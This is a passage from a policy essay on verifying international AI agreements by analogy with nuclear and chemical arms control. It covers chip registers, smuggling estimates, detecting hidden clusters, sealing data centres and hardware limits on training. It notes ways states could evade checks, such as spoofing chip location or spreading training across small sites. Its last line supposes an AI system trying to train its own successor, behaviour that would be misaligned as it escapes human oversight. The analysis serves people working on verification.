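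*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presented the case that yields should be measured at the test site because remote seismic methods were not accurate enough. The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. That rate gives the yield if the properties of the rock are known. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX on all Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, according to a 1988 account in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists.

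To test this, the two countries held a Joint Verification Experiment. An official statement in the Reagan Library (1988) announced the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August, which scientists from both sides were present to measure. The second followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic data, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at 68 per cent confidence, or about 1.6 at 95 per cent if the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. Even with good calibration, seismologists could have estimated a lawful 150-kiloton test at 240 kilotons.

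The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, came into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) reports that the parties finally agreed on yield measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those above 35. Inspectors therefore needed access to tests less than a quarter the size of the limit they were checking. MIRI's draft similarly starts monitoring at a hundredth of the level it bans.

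The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, forbids every nuclear explosion, so it removes the dispute over yield. Monitors still have to detect and identify each explosion, which is harder for smaller ones. According to a 1988 statement in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, outsiders could then monitor tests with high confidence down to 10 kilotons. The international network built since then can detect tests of about one kiloton almost anywhere, and it recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably smaller. It could miss a test of a few tonnes, or a larger one that a state muffled by setting it off in a big underground cavity.

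Very small nuclear tests also resemble subcritical experiments, which are lawful. In these experiments, weapons laboratories squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they do so underground at their old test sites. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of experiments that did start such a reaction. Russia denies it, and distant seismometers can't settle the matter. A new nuclear state would probably learn little from such small tests, so the ban may still prevent most of what its drafters feared. But disputes over compliance have continued, shifting from large explosions that everybody could detect to tiny ones that perhaps nobody can.

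### Limits that inspectors could count

New START, the American-Russian treaty that ran from 2011 to February 2026, is the best evidence that inspectors can verify a numerical limit. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. They exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other of movements and changes. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at operating bases.

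At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front end. The inspectors then counted the warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. Such sampling can detect cheating with few inspections. If a tenth of a country's missiles secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would catch at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Twenty checks would raise this to 88 per cent.

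The counting rules made verification easier by giving up some accuracy. A bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry many more, so nobody had to look inside its weapons bay or argue about a typical load. Warheads in storage did not count at all. The limit applied to a small number of large objects kept in known places. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The numerical limit remained, but most of the means of checking it were gone.

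Gottemoeller notes that the verification protocol of START, the 1991 predecessor, ran to 500 pages. But the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 set a binding limit with no verification measures, because the Bush administration thought friends did not need them.

### Bans on things with lawful uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a ban, but much of its inspection system exists to check lawful industry. It forbids toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), except for permitted purposes and in quantities that suit those purposes. A country may keep no more than a tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Thiodiglycol is harder to control because it can be turned into mustard gas in one step but is also used to make inks and dyes. Phosgene was used as a poison gas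 in the First World War, and plastics makers now use it in huge quantities.

Companies must therefore declare what they make or use above certain amounts, and international inspectors visit plants to check. The system has worked well for declared stocks, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. Finding undeclared stocks has been much harder. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But inspectors later found gaps in its declaration, and international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

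Biological weapons are even stronger evidence against the idea that a ban is easy to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a total ban, and its members have never agreed on a verification system. Verification is difficult largely because the same germs and fermenters can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, so a violation depends mainly on purpose. A small sample can also grow into a large stock, so inspectors have no useful minimum quantity to look for. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

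After signing the ban, the Soviet Union built up an enormous secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Even under a total ban, the fatal leak did not give other governments proof they could agree on.

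### How AI chips, training runs and model weights compare

In these cases, a ban was easier to verify than a limit when the banned object was distinctive, few legal objects looked like it, and a violation large enough to matter was large enough to detect. AI chips meet these conditions best, though whether a ban is easier to verify depends on which restraint the parties choose.

An inspector who opens a server can recognise an advanced AI chip, but finding one is harder than finding an SS-20 missile, which was more than 16 metres long. A chip fits in one hand and works in any building with enough power and cooling, so from a distance inspectors can only look for large groups of chips. Under a full shutdown, any covered chip that is running is a violation, which is close to Glitman's test. Destroying the chips would get closer still, because a chip that is switched off can be restarted.

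Lawful and unlawful activity are much harder to tell apart under a training halt than under the INF Treaty. At Votkinsk, inspectors had to distinguish between two similar pieces of hardware. In a data centre under a training halt, the same chips can do lawful or unlawful work, so guards counting chips at the gate would learn nothing about how they are used. At declared sites, a training halt therefore has more in common with a cap than with the INF ban.

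Depending on where the limit is set, the smallest violation that matters may involve a few thousand chips or a few dozen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules at that scale, although the technical methods will probably be possible to evade until there is much more research. The earlier example of a year-long run on about 7,000 H100s falls within that range, but a year-long run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need fewer than 80, far below it. Like the comprehensive test ban, a low limit outlaws activity too small for inspectors to find reliably. Many existing models are already above MIRI's limit, so a hidden run just over it might add little danger today, but it would add more as algorithms improve.

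Training runs are events, like nuclear tests, and a FLOP limit is open to the same kind of dispute as a kiloton limit. Inspectors would have a clear advantage with training, because a large run lasts for weeks and leaves logs, while an explosion is over in less than a second. But training produces no shock wave for seismologists in other countries to detect. Because inference can look like training from outside, inspectors would need access to the site or its records even to verify a ban on all training.

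The 1988 experiment suggests a way to reduce disputes over measurement. Each country could carry out a training run of known size on its own chips while the other measured the power use and network traffic, to test how accurately outsiders could estimate the FLOP count. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use and other physical signs of a given AI workload as an open problem, so these trials could provide new information. It would be better to hold them before an agreement depends on the results, since the nuclear trials came only after 14 years of argument.

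Model weights meet none of the conditions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Anyone with access can make a perfect copy, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file. One copy may be enough to matter. Weights are therefore more like germs than missiles, and a ban on possessing them would probably be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention. But weights can't be used without chips, and using a large model on a scale that would change the balance between states takes thousands of chips, so inspectors would do better to look for those than for the weights.

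## Finding the chips and deciding how many must stay visible

Inspectors cannot check what AI chips are doing until they know where the chips are. Capped development and a halt require the same search for undeclared chips, but they differ in how large a group of chips inspectors can safely miss. That size depends mainly on the training threshold.

### From sales records to a register

Each government would first order owners to declare their AI chips, then compare the declarations with sellers' records. In the procedure Scher and colleagues describe, chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, hand over sales data for the previous few years. Domestic authorities see all of the data, and foreign inspectors check samples. A company that bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000 would have to account for the other 2,000.

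Outsiders have already used public information to estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns most of them. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million for 31 March. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, so inspectors could register most of the world's chips by dealing with these five companies. If that share still held in March, everyone else had nearly six million H100-equivalents.

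Epoch AI explains that these totals are based on earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. They are weakest for China, where Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, without naming owners. Access to Huawei's books would help, but Huawei and its Chinese customers answer to the same government, which could have both omit the same chips from their records. For Nvidia's chips, the seller's records are at least held in China's rival, the United States.

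ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and put China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A day later, another ChinaTalk writer estimated that China's AI workloads need 2.8 million. I would not make much of how closely the estimates agree, because the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork and already knew the first figure. Even the difference of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a very large hidden cluster.

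A register of owners also doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers rent most of their computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers, which do not publish the figure. This matters less under a training halt, because nobody may train a frontier model on those chips. If a cap gave each country its own allowance, inspectors would also have to identify the customers.

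### What smuggling shows about the gaps

American export controls have tested how well a government can track chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what proportion of smuggling becomes public. It chose about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, although both methods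 depend heavily on the same kind of journalism.

The biggest alleged schemes went through established companies. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a firm that passed them on to China. In another case, reporters investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites, which left about 50,000 unexplained, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and the missing processors may not have gone to China. But treaty inspectors would make the same comparison between what a company bought and what is at its sites.

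Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and dozens of dealers there have offered them openly, so the Chinese government could probably find and declare a large share of them if it joined an agreement. It could also leave some out, and Nvidia's records would not show that those chips had reached the country.

Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, relays a Reuters report that American authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging. These trackers can help build a case against a smuggler, but they are less useful for a register, because a tracker in the packaging stays with the box when someone takes the server out.

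### Keeping registered chips in place

After counting the chips at a site, inspectors have to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. This would work immediately, but the host has to let them in. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location, which reveals less about the site but needs hardware that mostly does not exist yet.

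Location reports rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the request must have come from no more than 300 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. If a state extracts the key from the chip, however, a small computer at the declared address can send the replies while the chip works somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

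Older chips could get a version of location tracking through firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security updates to give owners a reason to install them. They expect this to work much better on private owners than on a state, which can refuse the update or break the protection.

MIRI's plan therefore relies on keeping chips in buildings monitored by guards and cameras. Owners could keep their chips and use them there for permitted work. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into shared, secured facilities, and foreign inspectors would accompany the larger transfers. Governments could offer owners cheap electricity as an incentive or buy the chips outright. They might also pay for broken chips so that nobody repairs them for a hidden site.

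The chips are concentrated, which helps the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts about 99 per cent of AI computing power in large data centres that owners could declare. But the remaining 1 per cent of the March stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### Watching the factories

A register goes out of date as soon as factories deliver more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to two million H100s. If half a per cent of that quarter's shipments went missing, the missing chips would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

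Inspectors would do best to start at the factory, where they could record each chip before it ships. This is fairly manageable for chips designed outside China, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. In China, inspectors would have to cover SMIC, the country's main contract manufacturer, and Huawei's own factories. Factories cut many chips from each silicon disc, or wafer. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

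Inspectors would have to count carefully, because by a rough calculation, about 1 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity for one month could supply the silicon for chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the figures for a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, imply that this would take about 13,400 Ascend 910C chips. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, so 670 wafers would be enough, assuming 40 usable pieces per wafer. Inspectors would also have to check the scrap, since a factory could report good silicon as waste. Memory might be easier to count, because AI chips need a special high-bandwidth type that only a few companies make.

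### Looking for undeclared sites

Sales records and factory checks will miss some chips, so inspectors also have to search for undeclared sites. A large cluster needs a lot of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for substations, transmission lines and warm roofs, and visiting any plant whose power use seems odd for its stated purpose. They mention sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

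They also rate each method by the size of cluster it could reveal to a foreign inspector. Satellite images are very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and useless at 100. Power monitoring is already useless at 1,000. Below that, inspectors would depend mostly on sales records, black-market intelligence and informants. The ratings are the team's judgements, and nobody has tested them against a state trying to hide something.

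Power use is also an unreliable guide to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. It estimates that Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses newer Google chips, has 293,000 on 210 megawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. A 20-megawatt building could hold 9,500 H100-equivalents or 28,000, depending on its chips. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, a hidden cluster of a given strength will become harder to notice over time.

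Epoch AI's corrections illustrate the problem. On 6 November 2026 it cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, mainly because it revised its estimate of the mix of chips. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. This was a known site whose owner was not trying to hide it. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had tied an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power to 86 sites, up from 26 per cent in March, and intelligence agencies presumably know more.

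National electricity statistics would be too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. Even with Huawei's less efficient chips, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 210 megawatts. China consumes roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts, so the cluster would account for less than 0.02 per cent. Inspectors would need local data from substations or images of power lines, and a state could disguise the cluster by placing it beside a factory that already had a substation and power lines.

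For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips, which have a narrow supply chain, than hunt for secret data centres. They add that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites train one model over a network. If a state can spread a run over many modest buildings, none of them has to look like a frontier data centre.

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and open sources as supplements in this search, which for them includes large, scattered collections of chips. For stronger assurance they look to whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which governments could set up with little new technology. How well these methods would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

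The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. With ten, it is less than 10 per cent. MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might make each person more likely to report. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. That rating seems too high for the smallest clusters, since a few trusted engineers could run one.

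### Challenge inspections

When a tip or a satellite image points to a particular building, inspectors need to go inside. MIRI's draft lets a party request a challenge inspection. If the agreement's Executive Council calls for one, the host must give access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may inspect people and vehicles that leave.

That search at the gate is essential because chips can be moved quickly. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in their servers weigh around 16 tonnes, and a crew could probably load them onto a couple of lorries within a day. The heavy power supply and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, but the owner could give innocent reasons for having it.

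A more serious weakness is that the draft requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China. Read literally, this lets either country veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and negotiators might treat a vote to block an inspection the same way.

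Inspectors can also make only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, though the Council can change this quota. If informants and power data pointed to 100 suspicious sites in one country, inspectors would need five years to visit them all. They would have to save their visits for the sites most likely to matter, and which sites those are depends on how big a hidden cluster has to be before it is dangerous.

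### How small a cluster matters

At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A training run that reaches MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. A run that reaches a looser cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 14.5 million chip-days, or about 145 days on 100,000 chips.

The table shows how many chips a violator would need if it were willing to wait a year, and what fraction of the world's stock they represent. The last column uses a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, which the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029 in one of its scenarios.

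| Training threshold | Chip-days to reach it | H100-equivalents needed for a one-year run | Fraction of a stock of 20.2 million | Fraction of a stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 79 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 million | 7,100 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 14.5 million | 39,600 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 5,000 |

One black-market dealer in China described a single order for 2,000 chips. If they were H100s, the buyer could reach the lower cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks but would need 20 years to reach the higher cap of 5 × 10^26. Another dealer said that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. Inspectors enforcing the higher cap could ignore a buyer of that size unless many such buyers were working together. But a buyer with 200 H100s could reach the lower cap in 145 days.

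MIRI's timetable for registering chips takes account of this. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. Scher and colleagues assume about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 2.5 times the rate used here. At their rate, a cluster at any of these size thresholds would reach 10^24 FLOP around its registration deadline.

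Larger clusters in the same band could finish much earlier. A cluster with 900 chips would not have to register until day 100, but it could complete the run in 13 days at MIRI's rate or 32 days at the slower rate. MIRI could close this gap by requiring owners to stop all training until they had registered, though authorities could hardly enforce that on clusters they had not found.

Taken literally, then, the lower limit requires near-perfect accounting of chips. The figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because 79 missing chips are harmless if they belong to 79 unconnected people. Distributed training also makes the looser cap harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each, and eight of those together would be enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year. Inspectors enforcing that cap could not safely ignore a site just because it had fewer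 than 39,600 chips.

The parties also do not have to catch every breach of a low limit. If they believe that real danger begins at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, they could ban everything above 10^24, concentrate on finding hidden groups of 7,000 chips, and treat the gap between the two thresholds as the margin that MIRI's low limit is meant to leave. The search would be as demanding as under a cap at 9 × 10^25, but some small violations would go undetected. Whether the parties could accept that is partly a political question, because a government that has given up a whole industry may not tolerate a rival's breach, even one that was probably too small to matter.

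### How much a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a well-run covert Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. Its forecasters think the figure for a covert American project is probably similar, though they have studied that less closely, and they say that possibly neither side will try. The estimate is a judgement, but the smuggling figures give some reason to take it seriously, since criminals alone may already have smuggled 3 per cent of the stock despite US efforts to stop them.

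Half a per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 101,000. That much hardware could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, 9 × 10^25 in 26 days and 5 × 10^26 in about 143 days, so a diversion of this size would be enough to breach all three thresholds in the table. The looser cap's greater tolerance for small errors hardly helps against an adversary who can divert that many chips.

The true number is probably higher now, because the stock has grown since March. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. At that pace, it would pass 200 million in the spring or summer of 2028.

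### Why growth raises the share that inspectors must verify

If the parties decide that no state may hide more than H chips out of a world stock of S, inspectors have to account for at least 1 − H/S of the stock. With H at 101,000 and S at 20.2 million, that is 99.5 per cent, so inspectors can miss one chip in 200. If S grows to 200 million and H stays the same, it is 99.95 per cent, and they can miss only one in 2,000. If they still miss one in 200, a million H100-equivalents could stay hidden, enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

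Growth in the world's stock of chips does not have to make a covert project more threatening relative to lawful ones. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide, and that roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research and development. The covert project would then have about 0.5% as much computing power as lawful researchers. This is a reasonable argument for growth if the main fear is that a cheat will pull ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker if the fear is that a training run of a certain size is dangerous whoever carries it out, as MIRI believes.

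Stopping chip production would keep S from rising. Inspectors would still have to find all existing chips, including those smuggled years ago, but only once. After that, they could correct the register instead of adding millions of entries to it. A hidden cluster would also slowly shrink for lack of spare parts. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, 100,000 would fall to about 77,000 after five years.

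Inspectors would still need to watch the factories. SMIC's advanced lines can make phone processors as well as AI chips, so a working line would not prove a violation unless the parties had agreed to shut down all advanced production. A freeze on production would also leave only today's chips in use, most of which cannot report their location securely. If production continued, new chips could have better security, and owners could gradually retire the old ones. This benefit depends on inspectors keeping control of the new chips from the start.

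Freezing chip production is a separate decision from capping or halting training. States could cap training and also freeze production, or they could halt training and keep building chips to serve more users. MIRI's draft tracks new chips but does not ban them. Krueger's version of stopping would dismantle the chip supply chain, so inspectors would get the full benefit of a fixed stock.

### What a shutdown makes easier

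A full shutdown would offset some of the difficulty that a low threshold creates for inspectors because, as Krueger argues, any large running cluster would be suspicious. Under a cap, inspectors would have to distinguish an undeclared cluster from lawful sites that change constantly. Between 28 October and 1 November 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, from 509,000 H100-equivalents to 1,019,000. While declared sites are growing at anything like that rate, a state can plausibly describe an unexpected building as an extension whose paperwork is late.

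Legal trade also helps smugglers hide. As long as companies may buy AI chips, a broker looking for 2,000 of them looks like an ordinary customer, and so does a firm that wants liquid cooling or a repair contract. After a shutdown and a production freeze, such requests would have few innocent explanations. A training halt would not make them stand out in this way, because companies would still need the same data centres, suppliers and technicians to run existing models.

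Even after a shutdown, a large power draw would not prove that a site held AI chips, because ordinary data centres, Bitcoin mines and smelters would still use tens of megawatts each. Inspectors would have to go inside to learn which chips, if any, were there. But they could narrow the list of sites more quickly than under a cap, since they would not first have to exclude hundreds of lawful AI sites. A shutdown would hardly help them find the smallest violations. The 79 chips that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year use between 60 and 170 kilowatts, roughly as much as a supermarket, so satellite analysts would not notice them even if every other AI chip in the world were off.

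## Confirming that chips are off or run only existing models

Once inspectors have registered the chips at a declared site, they must confirm that the chips are off if the agreement requires a full shutdown. Under a training halt, the chips may run as heavily as before, and inspectors must confirm that they are running existing models and not training new ones.

### Checking a site that should be off

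Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, eight to a server. Inspectors first compare serial numbers with the register and open a random sample of servers to confirm that the chips are inside. If the owner has emptied 1 per cent of the servers, freeing 1,000 chips, inspectors who open 300 have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding an empty one. If the owner has emptied only ten servers, freeing just enough chips to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, inspectors would have to open about 3,200 for the same chance. The owner might also leave failed chips in place of working ones, so inspectors should switch on part of the sample and time a standard calculation before they close the racks.

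Next, inspectors seal the racks and the switches that feed them power. A seal can't keep anyone out, but nobody can open the rack without breaking it, and the electronic seals that nuclear inspectors use also record when this happens. Monthly visits alone would be too infrequent, because the 100,000 chips running together could complete the 9 × 10^25 FLOP run in 26 days. Seals and cameras that report continuously would cover the time between visits, and inspectors would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

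Electricity readings are unusually informative at a closed site. Suppose lights, cameras and security there use 500 kilowatts. Ten servers at full power add roughly 100 kilowatts, an increase of a fifth. If the whole site were running, the same ten servers would make up less than 0.1 per cent of its load, and the normal ups and downs would hide them. An owner could bring in power through a second line or a generator, so inspectors should check the cooling too. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the heat that cooling water carries away is

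heat in kilowatts ≈ 4.2 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C.

The ten servers would therefore warm 2.4 litres of water per second by 10 degrees, which a simple sensor on a pipe can measure.

The parties could also remove parts, such as power supplies or fast network cards, and store them elsewhere under joint guard, so that breaking a seal would not be enough to restart the site. An owner could replace the power supplies fairly easily, because ordinary servers use similar ones. Removing the network equipment probably protects better against large runs, though a single server can still work without it.

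Future chips might make some of this work unnecessary. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would check for a current authorisation and stop the chip's essential operations if it found none. If authorisation required approval from both governments, either could keep the chips off by withholding its approval. The same team had earlier proposed a firmware version, which would be quicker to introduce, but a physical attack on a single point might defeat it. The newer design is for chips that nobody has made yet, so inspectors would still need seals and meters for existing chips.

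Inspectors can carry out these physical checks, such as sealing a rack, without seeing a company's code, model weights or customer data, which probably makes a suspicious government more willing to let them in. But they cannot tell from these checks whether staff copied the weights before the shutdown, what the chips were doing the month before, or whether researchers are improving algorithms on small computers.

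### How training differs from inference

A training halt allows the racks to stay on, so a power reading can no longer show whether a site is complying. The best candidate for telling permitted work from forbidden work is the traffic between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in training, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. A thousand-token answer to a user is about four kilobytes of text, some 50 million times smaller.

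The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips working in parallel, while a few tens are enough to serve even the largest models. Training also needs more memory than inference because it includes backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes how each parameter should change. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, while inference needs two or fewer. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.6 terabytes for training and at most 200 gigabytes for inference.

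The contrast is weaker inside a rack, where chips that share a model exchange a lot of data even during inference. How hard the chips are working is also a poor way to tell training from inference. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that during inference, a chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units fully busy, and then writes the answer token by token, which mostly keeps it waiting for memory. A server that handles long prompts might therefore have a similar power draw to one that is training.

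### Refitting a data centre for inference only

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, examines how governments could use the difference in traffic. Engineers would replace the fast cables between racks with ordinary ones, and could then add a simple device that caps the flow of data further. The table shows how long a rack would take to send one full set of updates for the 100-billion-parameter model.

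| Connection between racks | Speed per second | Time to send 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network as built | 400 gigabytes | Half a second |
| Ordinary cables | 100 megabytes | 33 minutes |
| Cables with a limiter | 100 kilobytes | 23 days |

The essay estimates that a strong model needs at least thousands of such steps in sequence. At 23 days each, a thousand steps would take more than 60 years. The essay also predicts that developers could design training methods that need much less communication, so the limits might only delay training.

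The limit of 100 kilobytes per second is based on what existing services need. The essay assumes that Google processes 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly three million H100-equivalents, with about 100 in each rack. Each rack would then handle about 6,000 tokens, or 20 to 25 kilobytes, per second. Text would fit well within the limit, but a single ordinary video stream needs several times that much. Loading 200 gigabytes through the limiter would take the same 23 days, so owners would also need a separate fast channel for loading approved models, and inspectors would have to control it.

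An industry trend is making this kind of refit harder. AI Central describes several partnerships since December 2025 that put the two phases of inference on different hardware. The first machine then has to pass its intermediate results to the second. For a 10,000-token prompt on a typical model with 70 billion parameters, these results come to about 3 gigabytes, which would take nine hours to send through a limiter. Owners would therefore have to keep both machines inside the same rack or sealed group.

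According to the essay, engineers could securely change the cables and fit the limiters with a year of lead time. This would be a lot of work, since the world's stock of chips in March 2026 would fill about 200,000 racks at 100 H100-equivalents per rack. Inspectors would also need seals and cameras at every site to make sure nobody put the fast cables back, so a refitted site needs most of the physical checks that a closed site does, plus the new devices.

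Each government must then trust devices that somebody else may have built. Friedman makes this objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international agreement. Plan A calls for declarations and refits covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Friedman argues that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the original declarations, and he notes that the project concedes that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. New chips could have some of the limits built in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that restrict how many other chips they can connect to, but owners would have to replace their existing chips to get them.

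### The October 2026 proposal for inference-only chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that starts from chip replacement. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus as a "hardwired" pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years, while people kept using existing models.

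Holliday explains that training needs certain operations that inference does not, and the new chips would restrict them. This would make training impractical rather than strictly impossible. Even someone with many of the chips could not efficiently train a successor to today's models. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only approved models. Because the restriction is in the hardware, it would apply equally to an AI system that tried to train its own successor.

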